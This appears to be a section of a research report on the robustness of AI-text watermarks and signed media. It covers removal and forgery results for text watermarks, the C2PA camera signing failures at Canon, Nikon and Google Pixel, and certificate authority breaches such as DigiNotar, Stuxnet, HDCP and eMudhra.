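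Zhang and colleagues tested a removal attack on three text watermarks. The average detection scores fell from 6.2 to 1.6, from 8.2 to 1.5 and from 3.5 to 0.7, all below the threshold for a detector with a 5 per cent false positive rate. GPT-4, used as a judge, favoured the original texts only slightly over the altered ones.

Christ and colleagues had already proved the narrower result that anyone who can make a model continue a text of their choosing can, with enough queries, get unmarked output from any undetectable scheme. They calculated that an 8,000-token response would cost $960.36 this way at GPT-4's 2023 prices, instead of 48 cents.

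Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, accept the theorem of Zhang and colleagues but dispute whether its assumptions hold in practice. If random changes could turn one good response into any other, the final text should show no trace of the original. They gave AI models the final text and asked which of two possible originals it came from. In 4,555 tests, after up to 1,000 changes, the models always identified the right one in the end. The best automated judge of quality scored only 77 per cent against human ratings. Attacks of this kind erased the mark 26 per cent of the time, and only about 10 per cent of the time once human reviewers excluded texts that had become worse.

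These results show that this route to removal was slow and unreliable with early-2025 models, but they are weak evidence that watermarks are safe from removal in general. Zhang and colleagues predicted that their assumptions would become easier to satisfy as models improved. In 2026 tests by Milis and colleagues, ordinary rephrasing by a small model erased 70 to 95 per cent of marks, depending on the scheme. Those tests measured similarity to the original automatically, whereas the 10 per cent figure comes from a stricter human standard. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025) proves another impossibility result, which applies even when the attacker edits each part of the output independently.

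None of these theorems gives an outsider a way to forge a mark. This matches the measurements by Milis and colleagues, in which keeping the key secret does more to prevent forgery than to prevent removal.

### Surviving edits and resisting forgery

A watermark that survives edits makes one kind of forgery easy, even without the key. Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, describe someone who has a model write a harmless text and then changes a few words to make it offensive. A robust watermark survives the changes, so the offensive text appears to come from the provider. An ordinary digital signature would fail if even one letter changed, which suits a company that has to answer for a text but makes the signature useless to a teacher looking for lightly edited AI essays.

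Christ and Gunn propose two tests for the same text. The first is robust and shows whether the model probably contributed to the text. The second, which is deliberately fragile, looks for a hidden signature and returns only the passage that the model wrote word for word. Anyone can run the second test with a public key, but only the holder of the secret key can create a text that passes it.

Both tests rely on a pseudorandom code, an error-correcting code that looks like random noise to anyone without the decoding key. The key is a large set of checks, each of which adds the values at a few positions in the text and tests whether the sum is even. Unmarked text passes about half of the checks by chance, and marked text passes noticeably more. Editing some of the words disrupts some of the checks, but marked text still passes more than half unless the edits are extensive. The proof relies on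 a standard assumption in cryptography, that large systems of equations are hard to solve when some of the answers are wrong.

*Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) proves that Christ and Gunn's codes also withstand attackers who adapt their changes to what they have seen. *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (2026) gives the first public-key pseudorandom code for binary data that withstands edits such as insertions and deletions. "Public key" has an unusual meaning here, because the public key creates codewords and the secret key detects them. Publishing the public key lets anyone add the basic mark, so a provider that wants to prove authorship still needs a signature inside the mark.

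*Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) aims for watermarks that survive a small number of edits even if the editor knows the secret key. With such a scheme, a leaked key would not help anyone remove marks by light editing, but it would still allow forgery, because the same key embeds the mark.

*Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) traces part of the difficulty to how earlier theory defined attacks. An attacker trying to remove a watermark could study marked texts and query the detector, but an attacker trying to cause a false detection could do neither. That definition is reasonable for honest writers who have never seen the model's output, but it doesn't cover someone trying to frame a company or protect honest people who read AI text and pick up some of its phrasing.

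They instead require that a text pass the detector if and only if it is close to something the model wrote for the attacker, which covers both kinds of attack. Closeness has to be defined in advance, and in the version they construct it means that a passage differs from the original by a limited number of substituted symbols. The scheme can also recover the original passage, so an investigator looking at the offensive text could see the harmless version and judge who was responsible for the difference.

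The guarantee holds even if the verification key is public, but not if the watermarking key leaks, because the thief can then do whatever the provider can. It also doesn't cover inserted or deleted words. In October 2026, Milis and colleagues still judged that no cryptographic scheme for text was robust, fast and publicly verifiable at once.

In *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*, Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025) similarly found no existing image watermarking scheme that combined robustness, unforgeability and public detection, but they proved that one could exist. The software would compute a short numerical summary of the image, sign that summary, and hide the summary and signature in the image as a watermark. The detector would check the signature and compare the hidden summary with a fresh one. The summary would have to stay nearly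 the same when someone compresses or resizes the image, but no attacker could be able to match it with a different image. The best current summarising models fail the second requirement, and the researchers concluded that the scheme was impractical without a leap in deep learning.

Two less ambitious proposals keep the symmetric design but use several keys. One, described in *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (Aremu, Hussein and colleagues, 2025), picks one of r keys at random for each response and accepts a text only if the detector finds exactly one key's mark. Forgers who learn the pattern from a mixture of outputs tend to reproduce several marks at once. With four keys, they can in theory succeed in at most 42 per cent of attempts, provided that the keys' detectors respond independently and with equal probability. In tests, the success rate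 for forging harmful text fell from as much as 87 per cent to as little as 1 per cent. But someone who steals one of the keys can produce a text that carries only that key's mark, which the detector will accept.

Milis and colleagues use two keys and publish one of them. The software chooses between the keys at random for each token, so the two keys' scores should be about equal in an untouched text. Forging the mark with only the public key raises only that key's score, and erasing the mark lowers only that score. The provider, who has both keys, can test for the imbalance. Their strongest forgery succeeded on almost all texts, but this test caught most of those. They do not claim that the scheme is unforgeable, and its protection depends on the second key staying private, because a thief with both keys could keep the scores balanced.

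## Cameras that signed false images, 2010 to 2026

In four published cases between 2010 and 2026, outsiders produced false pictures with camera or phone signatures that the validators of the day accepted. Canon's system in 2010 and Nikon's in 2011 failed through key extraction, because researchers copied signing keys out of the cameras. The Nikon Z6 III in 2025 and Google's Pixel phones in 2026 failed through signing misuse, in which the devices signed false images although nobody had obtained the keys. The people who found these flaws announced all four, so we can't tell from these cases how often anyone has done the same in secret.

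| System | Demonstrated | Failure | Maker's visible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canon Original Data Security | November 2010 | Key extraction | Warned customers, offered no fix |
| Nikon Image Authentication | April 2011 | Key extraction | None of substance, according to the finders |
| Nikon Z6 III, using C2PA | September 2025 | Signing misuse | Suspended the service, revoked all certificates |
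| Google Pixel Camera, using C2PA | August 2026 | Signing misuse | Apparently removed a label from one video |

### Canon's system, 2010

Years before C2PA existed, Canon offered its Original Data Security system for pictures that might be used as evidence. A supported camera signed each photograph, and the customer checked the signature with a verification kit from Canon. A positive result was supposed to show that nobody had altered the picture or the GPS location recorded with it. News agencies including the Associated Press used the system, according to ElcomSoft, a Moscow company that makes forensic software.

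On 30 November 2010, ElcomSoft announced in *Canon Original Data Security System Compromised* that it had extracted signing keys from Canon cameras and used them to sign altered pictures. Canon's own verification kit accepted the pictures as originals. The affected cameras ranged from the entry-level EOS 1000D to the professional EOS-1D Mark IV. ElcomSoft withheld the technical details and notified Canon and the CERT Coordination Center, which handles reports of security flaws. It also published a set of fakes, including one of an astronaut planting a Soviet flag on the moon.

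ElcomSoft had a commercial interest in publicity, and its chief executive, Vladimir Katalov, even called the entire system useless. But anyone who owned Canon's kit could test the fakes, and Canon later acknowledged in an undated customer notice, *Alteration of image originality verification data*, that the kit could wrongly verify retouched images as authentic. The notice attributes the problem to an outside analysis of Canon's firmware, the software built into the camera, and lists three affected kits. It tells worried customers to contact their nearest support centre, but offers no repaired version and no advice on pictures they had already verified.

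Those older pictures were the harder problem. Katalov asked how anyone could know that others hadn't been making perfect fakes for years, and Canon had no good answer. Anyone with the key could sign any picture with any location, and the kit would give the same result as for an original. Neither company's account mentions an independent time-stamp. One could have shown which signatures were made before the key was extracted, but only if someone knew when that first happened.

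Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) had also certified the system's version for the EOS-1D Mark III camera in August 2007, at the second of seven levels in the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products. The IPA revoked the certification on 1 July 2011, seven months after ElcomSoft's announcement, and its entry for the product refers readers to Canon's advisory. Revoking the product's certification did not withdraw a signing certificate, so it did not make customers' kits reject forged pictures.

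Canon now offers a different system. In an announcement dated 11 May, Canon (2026) described a C2PA-based service for news organisations, initially in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, that works with two of its cameras. The service issues certificates and applies trusted time-stamps, so Canon could have a compromised camera's certificate revoked while earlier time-stamped pictures stayed valid, provided that validators checked for the revocation. Canon apparently lacked this option in 2010.

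### Nikon's first system, 2011

Five months after the Canon announcement, ElcomSoft reported the same kind of failure at Nikon. *Nikon Image Authentication System* (Katalov, 2011) describes a design close to the basic signature scheme that C2PA uses. The camera hashed the image data and the metadata, such as the camera settings, separately and signed each hash with a 1,024-bit RSA key.

Nikon's cameras handled the private signing key badly enough that ElcomSoft's researchers could extract it and forge signatures without factoring a 1,024-bit number. They signed a set of manipulated images, and Nikon's software accepted them all as genuine. According to ElcomSoft (2011), the weakness affected all nine then-current models with the signing feature, from the D200 to the D3X.

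ElcomSoft says it contacted Nikon's branches in the United States, Europe and Japan and got only a standard reply advising it to ask its dealer for support. Katalov also complained that Canon had still done nothing about its own cameras after half a year.

Katalov said a proper fix would require Nikon to redesign how its cameras stored the key, generate a new key, and update its verification software to reject the old one. Nikon would also have to admit publicly that the older cameras had a problem. Katalov doubted that the company would think this worth the trouble.

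The third of these steps would have been especially damaging. Katalov wrote that the loss of the key invalidated the signatures of all current models, which suggests that the cameras shared one key, or at least that Nikon's software could not distinguish one camera's signatures from another's. In that case, Nikon could have blocked the forgeries only by rejecting the old key, and with it every genuine photograph that those cameras had signed.

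### The Nikon Z6 III, 2025

Nikon tried again with C2PA on 27 August 2025, when it released firmware 2.00 for the Z6 III, the first camera to support its Nikon Authenticity Service. Owners could request a certificate through Nikon's cloud service and load it onto the camera. Nikon (2025) said that this would let them prove a photo was taken with a Nikon camera, and presented the service as mainly for media organisations and creators who need a high level of trust. According to the launch announcement, there were some restrictions on shooting with the feature turned on, and the camera would not attach provenance information to images edited in the camera.

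About a week later, the photographer Adam Horshack showed that Nikon had overlooked another way for outside material to get into a signed picture. One of the camera's shooting modes combines several exposures but did not check where they all came from. The camera signed a picture whose entire visible content, the words "Hacked by Horshack!", came from a second camera that had no credentials. The Content Authenticity Initiative's online Verify tool accepted the picture as a genuine Z6 III photo, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability*.

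"Obviously I haven't compromised the underlying C2PA cryptographic mechanism itself," the photographer Horshack wrote in a post that appears in Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III* (2025). Everything a validator can check was in order, and only the content the camera had signed was false.

Later that month, Horshack got the same camera to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airliner. The signed image was an exact digital copy of the generated one, so it had none of the blur or glare that can reveal a photograph of a screen.

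PetaPixel suggested that the camera could refuse unsigned images in the affected mode, or leave combined exposures unsigned, which Horshack had also proposed. Either change would require new firmware and would not affect pictures that cameras with the old firmware had already signed.

Nikon responded much faster than it reportedly had in 2011. It confirmed the problem on 4 September and had suspended the service by the next day, according to the notice in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025). Later in September, it told registered users by email that it would invalidate every certificate issued between the launch and the suspension, and that the credentials on their pictures could no longer serve as proof of provenance.

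Honest early users therefore lost their credentials along with everyone else. Nikon could hardly have avoided this, because every Z6 III with the new firmware had the flaw and Nikon had no evident way to tell which owners had misused it. There was also no safe revocation date. In the photo agency example, pictures from before the March theft were beyond suspicion, but the Z6 III had been able to sign false images since the day the service started. Fortunately for Nikon, this was only about nine days earlier.

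### Why Nikon's revocation had so little effect

According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*, the suspension only prevented new users from installing certificates. A camera that already had one could go on signing images until it next synchronised with Nikon's cloud, when it deleted the certificate. An owner who wanted to make false images could therefore keep the certificate by not synchronising.

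Revocation should have made up for this, because it doesn't depend on the camera. Yet public validation tools continued to accept Horshack's images after Nikon revoked the certificates. The open-source C2PA software could check for revocation, but PetaPixel reports that the available tools did not do so by default. The false images failed validation when Horshack forced the tools to run the check.

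Nikon had made the revocation available, and the software could find it but did not check for it by default. C2PA's rules leave that default to software developers, and Nikon could not change it in other people's software. Horshack asked the developers of one validation tool to turn the check on by default, and told PetaPixel that Nikon had done everything it possibly could.

For a while, whether one of these pictures passed verification depended on the site or tool used to check it. heise online's *Photo news* reports that Nikon switched off C2PA verification on its own online systems for all its cameras, not just the Z6 III. Other sites still accepted the false images, but a tool with the revocation check turned on would reject them. After the incident, Golaszewski and colleagues still found two validators that disagreed about a revoked Nikon certificate.

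heise online drew two lessons. It wanted validators everywhere to stop accepting photos from a Z6 III with firmware 2.00, and it proposed that camera makers inspect one another's firmware for such gaps before release, even if this delayed a product. The second idea seems well suited to this kind of flaw. Finding it took no cryptographic skill, only familiarity with an ordinary camera feature and some thought about how it would interact with signing. Competing engineers would have both. A review like this would have done less for the 2011 cameras, where finding the weakness required an analysis of how the key was stored.

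heise online also guessed that the actual damage was small, because few people were using content credentials and the full extent of the problem took weeks to become known. That is plausible, but no one has published a count of false images from the affected cameras.

Nikon said it would announce when the service resumed. A year later, Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (25 August 2026) reported that the service was still disabled. Nikon released firmware 2.01 for the Z6 III on 14 October 2026, but the changes listed in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) cover lenses, exposure faults and menu names, not the provenance function. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report that the service has returned.

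### Google's Pixel camera app, 2026

Google designed its phones to prevent both kinds of failure. The Pixel Camera app on the Pixel 10 reached Assurance Level 2, the highest security rating that C2PA's conformance programme currently defines. A dedicated security chip protects the signing keys, and Google's certificate authority issues a certificate for a new key only after the phone's hardware provides evidence that the request comes from a genuine app on a secure device. Google (2025) describes this evidence as difficult to forge.

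The protection does stop casual forgery. A reporter for Android Authority tried to pass off an AI-edited picture as one straight from a Pixel 10's camera, and started with basic methods such as swapping the credentials of two images. These all failed, as expected when the signature depends on a hash of the picture.

On 25 August 2026, the security researcher David Buchanan published an AI-generated image with a credential from the Pixel Camera app (*C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, 2026). The Verify tool presented it as an unedited photograph. Buchanan also uploaded a false video to YouTube, which labelled it "Captured with a camera".

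Buchanan had taken control of the phone's operating system without extracting any keys from the security chip, which signs what the operating system gives it. The hardware evidence shows, for example, that the phone started with the manufacturer's software and which security update it has, but according to Buchanan, it cannot reliably show that somebody has since taken over the running system through a flaw. Google's servers therefore continued to issue certificates to a phone that was no longer trustworthy.

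This is the same type of failure as on the Z6 III, but broader. Horshack used a gap in one camera feature, which a modest firmware change would close. Someone who controls a phone's operating system can choose everything the camera app appears to have signed, so repairing the app alone won't help.

Before Buchanan's post, Google had written in its description of the Pixel 10 that a credential is only as secure as the app and operating system behind it, and that both need current security patches. A validator's result does not include this warning.

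It is unclear how far the demonstration applies to Google's newest phones. Buchanan presents it as an attack on the strongest implementation and quotes Google on the Level 2 rating. But Google's 2025 announcement claims that rating for the app on the Pixel 10, and Buchanan reports testing the latest software route on the older Pixel 8a and 9a. The argument about control of the operating system applies to any phone that works this way, and Buchanan says the takeover software supported most Pixel models with that month's updates.

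### Can Google patch the weakness?

Buchanan concludes that C2PA on Android is "broken, in a way that cannot be realistically patched". This claim covers two kinds of flaw, and the evidence is stronger for one of them.

Google can patch software flaws, and Buchanan expects it to do so eventually. It can then refuse certificates to phones that haven't installed the update. This works only if the patch arrives before attackers exploit the flaw, and in August 2026 it had not. Publicly available software could take over fully patched Pixel phones, so a forger no longer needed special equipment or much expertise. Buchanan attributes this partly to language models helping people find flaws faster than Google can issue updates. Governments, and companies that break into phones for the police, also collect flaws that they don't disclose. Buchanan argues that these groups' forgeries would matter most,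 and that requiring prompt updates gives little protection against flaws the manufacturer doesn't know about.

Hardware flaws are harder to fix, because a manufacturer can't replace the components of phones it has already sold. Buchanan first signed false images with a low-cost physical attack, which still works on Pixel phones. The attack also worked on an inexpensive Samsung phone until a security update turned on an extra protection. Buchanan notes that Samsung probably didn't make this change in response to the attack, but it shows that software can sometimes block a particular attack on hardware, though not that the phone would resist a different one.

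The claim is convincing for Pixel phones now in use and attackers with some resources, but less convincing for all future Android phones. New models could have better hardware, and Google wrote in 2025 that it was working with C2PA to define assurance levels that "push protections even deeper into hardware". Buchanan expected Apple, which designs both its phones and their software, to be in a stronger position. The following month, InfoQ reported on Apple's Reference Image, which signs pixel data at the sensor.

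The risk depends little on how many phone owners would go to this trouble to fake a photo. Hardly any would, but a single compromised phone can sign false images made by other people, and a credential matters most in a dispute where someone has a strong motive to cheat.

Revocation is also less useful against a compromised Pixel than against a stolen company key, because Google uses each Pixel key and certificate for exactly one image. This is meant to stop outsiders from linking a phone's pictures to one another and perhaps connecting an anonymous post to one under the owner's real name. Google's CA checks the device without learning who the user is, and the company says it keeps no logs of information, such as IP addresses, that could tie a certificate to a person.

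Under this design, Google can revoke the certificate of an exposed forgery without invalidating any honest picture. But other forgeries from the same phone are still certified, and their certificates offer investigators no obvious way to find them. Google could also revoke all the certificates it gave to a vulnerable phone model, if its records allow that, or stop issuing new ones to it. Both measures would mainly affect honest owners. Far more owners would be affected than in Nikon's case, because Pixel 10 phones attach credentials to every photo the camera app takes, according to *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025).

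Neither Google nor C2PA appears to have published a reply to Buchanan, who says the relevant parties had at least 90 days' notice. The only visible reaction came on the day of publication, when the "Captured with a camera" label disappeared from the YouTube video. Buchanan assumed someone at Google had removed it by hand, and linked to another false video instead. Removing the label does not affect the phone or any other file it has signed.

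Google meanwhile continued to extend the system. On 2 September 2026, a week after Buchanan's post, The News International's *Google Messages adds AI-detection to every chat photo* (2026) reported that users of Google's messaging app could now check the credentials of photos, videos and audio files in their chats. This gives more people access to genuine provenance information, but it also exposes more people to forged credentials.

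### A valid time-stamp for a picture that did not exist yet

Buchanan's *How to Hack Time, With C2PA*, published on 2 October 2026, showed that a forger who controls a phone can backdate a picture even when the time-stamp service works correctly. An independent service supplies the time-stamp, which is meant to prevent such backdating.

The demonstration was a picture of a lottery ticket with the winning EuroMillions numbers for 28 August 2026. It had a valid credential and a valid time-stamp from several hours before the draw. Buchanan had photographed a real ticket that day and altered the numbers after the draw, deliberately leaving the editing easy to see. The alteration didn't break the signature, because the signature covered none of the file.

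C2PA allows a signer to leave parts of a file out of the hash that ties the manifest to the image. It does so because some formats, such as PNG, contain checksums that software has to correct after inserting the manifest. If the hash included such a checksum, the correction would invalidate the signature. In the lottery picture, the exclusion covered the whole file, so the camera's key signed a hash that covered none of it, and the time-stamp service accurately dated that signature.

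Buchanan credits Neal Krawetz, a researcher who worked with Golaszewski, with pointing out the general weakness in June 2025, which is that anyone can alter excluded parts of a file without detection. This is a limited problem in an ordinary manifest, because an honest signer has no reason to exclude the picture. Buchanan added that a dishonest signer can exclude it deliberately. None of the validation tools Buchanan could find in October flagged anything unusual about the result.

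The finding applies to more than lottery tickets. Comparing a file's time-stamp with a revocation date makes sense only if the signature prevents undetected changes to the content. A validator therefore has to determine what the signature covers before using the comparison as evidence.

The Pixel 10 raises a further doubt about time-stamps, which no one has yet tested publicly. Google built a time-stamping authority into the phone so that photographers can get a time-stamp without a connection. Google says the authority's clock runs in a secure environment, separate from the clock that the user can set, and synchronises with a trusted source whenever the phone is online. Buchanan is highly sceptical but has not evaluated it. The signature and its date both come from the same phone, so no outside service independently confirms the date. Whether a compromised operating system could obtain a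 false date depends on how well the secure environment isolates its clock.

Validators could easily reject a file whose signature covers none of it. Files in which the signer has excluded only a small part are harder to judge, because in some formats a small change can alter the whole appearance of an image. Buchanan first planned to recommend abolishing exclusions, but dropped the idea because some formats need them. Buchanan instead proposes that C2PA list exactly which parts of each file type a signer may exclude, and require validators to enforce the list. Unlike a revocation check, this test would need only the file, with no connection to a CA. It would also catch existing files once developers added it to their validators.

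## Earlier breaches of certificate authorities, code signing and copy protection

The camera failures were demonstrations with no known victims. Websites, software and video equipment have depended on secret keys for much longer, and in some breaches attackers used the keys against real people. Four of these breaches suggest how long a stolen key can go unnoticed and how much its owner can repair afterwards. In 2010, the Stuxnet worm appeared with stolen code-signing certificates, and the master key of a copy-protection system leaked. In 2011, attackers broke into the Dutch CA DigiNotar, and in October 2026, eight intermediate certificates at the Indian company eMudhra failed.

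### Websites, programs and photographs

When a browser connects to a website, the server signs data specific to that connection. The browser checks the signature against the site's certificate, and nobody needs the signature again. If the certificate can no longer be trusted, the site can get a new one, often within hours, and later visits work normally.

This holds even for very large replacements. In July 2026, the CA HARICA had to revoke almost four months of server certificates because it had broken its own issuing policy, though no key had leaked. Sites that renewed before the revocation lost nothing. CESNET's *Information on HARICA Incidents* (2026) told administrators that the certificates, issued as recently as 20 July, would become invalid on 25 July, and advised them to automate renewal.

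People may install a program years after its developer signed it, so Windows may have to check a signature whose certificate has expired. Microsoft's signing system handles this much as C2PA does, with independent time-stamps and dated revocation.

Signed software is therefore a better guide to signed media than websites are. However, developers can release an update with a fresh signature, which many programs install automatically, while published photographs have no such mechanism. Suppose a newspaper has one website and 200,000 signed photographs. One new certificate repairs the site if the web key leaks, but if the photo-signing key leaks, the newspaper may have to sign all the photographs again, and the new signatures would not reach copies on other people's sites and disks.

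### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar issued certificates for websites and for Dutch government services. An intruder entered its network on 17 June 2011 and created the first false certificates on 10 July, according to *Black Tulip*, the security company Fox-IT's final report on the breach, published in 2012. Fox-IT counted at least 531 false certificates, in names that included Google, Skype and the CIA.

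DigiNotar kept its CA keys in hardware security modules, but the intruder controlled the servers that sent the modules instructions, and so didn't need to extract the keys. This was signing misuse, as on the Pixel phones, but because DigiNotar was a CA, each misuse produced a certificate in somebody else's name.

DigiNotar noticed the false certificates on 19 July and revoked those it could identify, but did not warn browser makers or the public. It missed one that was valid for all of Google's sites. In late August, a user in Iran asked on a Google help forum about a warning in Chrome, which had a built-in list of the CAs Google used. DigiNotar revoked the certificate on 29 August, seven weeks after the intruder made it.

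Until then, DigiNotar's status server had returned "good" to browsers that checked the false Google certificate. Fox-IT used the server's logs to estimate the damage. They recorded queries from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, where someone had evidently redirected traffic to read it. This isn't a count of people, because a household can share one address and one person can have different addresses on different days. No comparable estimate exists for any of the forged camera credentials, and one would be hard to make because a C2PA validator that works offline leaves no trace at the CA.

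Microsoft, Mozilla and Google began to block DigiNotar on 29 and 30 August. Mozilla at first exempted certificates that DigiNotar had issued under the Dutch government's root. On 3 September, after Fox-IT's early findings, the government stopped trusting those certificates too and took over the company's operations. Microsoft delayed its final update in the Netherlands by about a week so that public services could replace their certificates. Apple updated its computers on 9 September and its phones only in October. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September.

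Browser makers had to remove DigiNotar entirely because nobody could list every certificate the intruder had issued. The intruder had tampered with logs, and Fox-IT found serial numbers that it could not match to any known certificate. C2PA would face the same problem if one of its certificate authorities had unreliable records.

The websites recovered by getting new certificates from other CAs, but this did not solve the problem for signed documents. DigiNotar had also issued certificates for electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones, and it had to revoke them after the Dutch telecoms regulator, OPTA, ended its registration in September. Anyone holding a contract signed in 2010 without an independent time-stamp could no longer use the certificate to show that it was signed before the break-in. A photographer whose camera signed offline is in the same position. For media,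 the case is a good guide to how a CA fails and how others discover the failure, but only the part about documents is a useful guide to recovery.

### Stuxnet's certificates, 2010

Stuxnet was a worm that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. It installed a driver, a type of program with deep access to Windows. The driver had a valid signature from Realtek, a Taiwanese company whose sound chips are in many PCs.

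*W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011), by Falliere, O Murchu and Chien of the security company Symantec, dates this signature to 25 January 2010. VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian antivirus company, reported the worm on 17 June, nearly five months later. VeriSign, the CA, revoked Realtek's certificate on 16 July. The next day, the antivirus company ESET identified a new driver signed with a key belonging to JMicron, another Taiwanese chip company, so whoever was behind Stuxnet evidently had a second key ready when VeriSign revoked the first certificate. VeriSign revoked JMicron's certificate on 22 July.

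Nobody has publicly established how the attackers got the keys. Both companies had offices in the same science park in Hsinchu, which led to speculation about a physical theft, but malware on their computers would explain the leak equally well.

Revocation did little for computers that already had the worm, because Windows did not check for revocation when it loaded a driver. Realtek's certificate had also expired in June, but Windows still accepted the driver because its time-stamp dated from January, when the certificate was valid. Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers by the end of September, about 60 per cent of them in Iran.

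VeriSign had the same problem as the photo agency in choosing a revocation date. Software that compares signing and revocation dates still accepts the malicious driver if the revocation is dated 16 July. Dating it January blocks that driver, but also every legitimate Realtek driver signed since. There seem to be no reports of legitimate Realtek drivers failing in large numbers, but this may only be because Windows was not checking for revoked certificates.

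Antivirus software and Microsoft's patches stopped Stuxnet. The software recognised the worm's files, and the patches fixed the flaws that had let it spread. A platform could similarly keep a record of a known forged photograph and flag copies. But an antivirus company can also examine what a suspicious program does, and Stuxnet's behaviour helped expose it. A forged photograph does nothing when someone opens it, so an investigator has only the picture, its metadata and whatever is known about the scene.

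Of the four cases, Stuxnet is the most similar to the theft of a C2PA signing key. In both, the thief signs once in a respected name, an honest timestamping service can date the signature, and the signed file circulates for as long as people keep copies. The harm from a false picture can be harder to undo, because people who have seen it may go on believing it after a platform takes it down, whereas removing the Stuxnet driver from a computer ends the harm from that copy.

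### The HDCP master key, 2010

High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), which Intel developed, encrypts video between a player and a television to prevent recording from the cable. In the original version, the licensing body calculated 40 secret keys for each device from a secret 40-by-40 table of numbers, called the master key. Each device also has a public identifier. When a player and a television connect, they exchange identifiers, and each uses the other's identifier to choose which of its own secret keys to add up. If both sets of keys came from the master key, the two sums match, and the devices use that number to set up the encryption. This version uses the match, rather than signatures, to decide whether two devices may connect.

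In September 2010, someone anonymously posted the HDCP master key online, and Intel confirmed within days that it was genuine. How and when that person obtained the key remains unknown, but it need not have been stolen in a break-in. Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues (2001) had warned in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* that the secret keys from about 40 devices would be enough to work out the master key.

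HDCP had a form of revocation in which discs and broadcasts could carry lists of banned identifiers, and players would refuse to send video to any device on the list. This works if someone copies the keys of one television. With the master key, however, a person can calculate valid secret keys for any identifier. Each identifier has 40 binary digits, exactly 20 of them ones, so there are about 138 billion identifiers. The licensing body could not ban them faster than someone could switch to another, and banning all of them would have blocked video to every legitimate television.

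Intel told reporters that using the key would require someone to build a chip, and threatened legal action against anyone who did. In *Decrypting HDCP-protected Video Streams Using Reconfigurable Hardware* (2011), Lomb and Güneysu of Ruhr University Bochum reported a working decoder on a programmable circuit board that cost about 200 euros. They thought the decoder was of little practical use to pirates, who had easier ways to copy films.

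The industry never replaced the master key in equipment it had already sold. A newer version of HDCP, introduced in 2008, uses public-key cryptography and does not depend on the leaked table. Manufacturers built it into later products, and film studios came to require it for most 4K video. Ordinary high-definition video continued to use the old version because millions of televisions supported no other version. Recovery therefore took as long as people took to buy new equipment, and it covered only the newer content.

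HDCP is the closest precedent for a leaked watermark key, because both systems check with a symmetric secret and neither has time-stamps. With HDCP, the equipment that did the checking could not be changed. Google and Anthropic can replace a watermark key on their own detection servers, but they cannot change the content that people have already saved. If providers built detectors with symmetric keys into phones or cameras, they would have both problems.

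HDCP's failure made copying easier but did not mislead viewers, so studios could keep using it as a legally backed obstacle. But a watermark would lose most of its value as evidence if anyone could forge it, even if forging it were illegal and a little inconvenient.

### eMudhra, October 2026

eMudhra, based in Bengaluru, was one of the few Indian CAs whose roots the major browsers accepted. In April 2025, it created new intermediate certificates in a formal procedure called a key ceremony. An error left the private keys of eight certificates weak enough for outsiders to recover. The company says this went undetected for 18 months and through two independent audits, as reported by Greig (2026), in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*. India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, identified six of the certificates as meant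 for websites and two for code signing, according to Kumar (2026), in *CERT-In warns of security risk in eight eMudhra digital certificates*. Anyone with the keys could have impersonated a website or made malicious software appear to come from a trusted publisher.

Mozilla's public record of the incident, *Private key compromise of eMudhra Intermediate Certificates* (2026), links to a fault from 2025 that may have been an early warning. eMudhra had published revocation lists for new intermediate certificates, but the signatures on the lists failed because the keys behind them "did not match the exact keys expected", according to the explanation in Mozilla's tracker. eMudhra now attributes the 2026 incident to a second, weak set of keys that it published in place of the intended ones, a mistake that could cause the same failure. Nobody has confirmed that the two faults are connected.

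A researcher who goes by Wayne reported the problem on Saturday 17 October and proved it by signing a short message with each key. The report arrived at 18:05 UTC, according to Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026). Mozilla received it at 20:06 and had blocked the certificates in Firefox by 22:59, according to Jackson's statement in *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*. Chrome blocked them the same day, Apple on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October. eMudhra says it revoked the certificates within 14 hours of the discovery.

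Firefox and Chrome could act so quickly because they regularly fetch lists of blocked certificates, without a browser update or restart. Chrome's list blocked the keys as well as eMudhra's certificates for them, because another CA, Sectigo, had also issued certificates for some of the same keys, giving those keys a second route to a trusted root. A C2PA validator that rejected only one certificate could leave a similar gap.

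Many other programs keep their own copy of a trust list and never check whether a certificate has been revoked. Jackson's *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a website that tracked the repairs, listed fixes for the Go programming language, the Electron app framework and Ubuntu Linux, among others, but none yet for Node.js. On a Mac, the operating system blocked the certificates, but a built-in command-line download program still accepted them. Otto's *eMudhra kills its certificate business after researchers cracked its private keys* (2026) reports that Node.js had been updated by 22 October.

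Jackson advised the operators of other trust lists that they need not act if their software reliably checks for revocation and rejects a certificate when it gets no answer. C2PA validators don't meet that condition, because they can mark a manifest as Trusted without finding any revocation status. Jackson advised the remaining operators to block individual certificates if they could, and otherwise to consider removing the root. Mozilla removed the root from its list on 20 October to protect other programs that use the list, accepting that those programs would lose access to some legitimate websites until the sites changed certificates. Google announced that it would do the same in Chrome, and eSecurity Planet's *Chrome Removes eMudhra Root* (2026) advised site owners on finding and replacing affected certificates.

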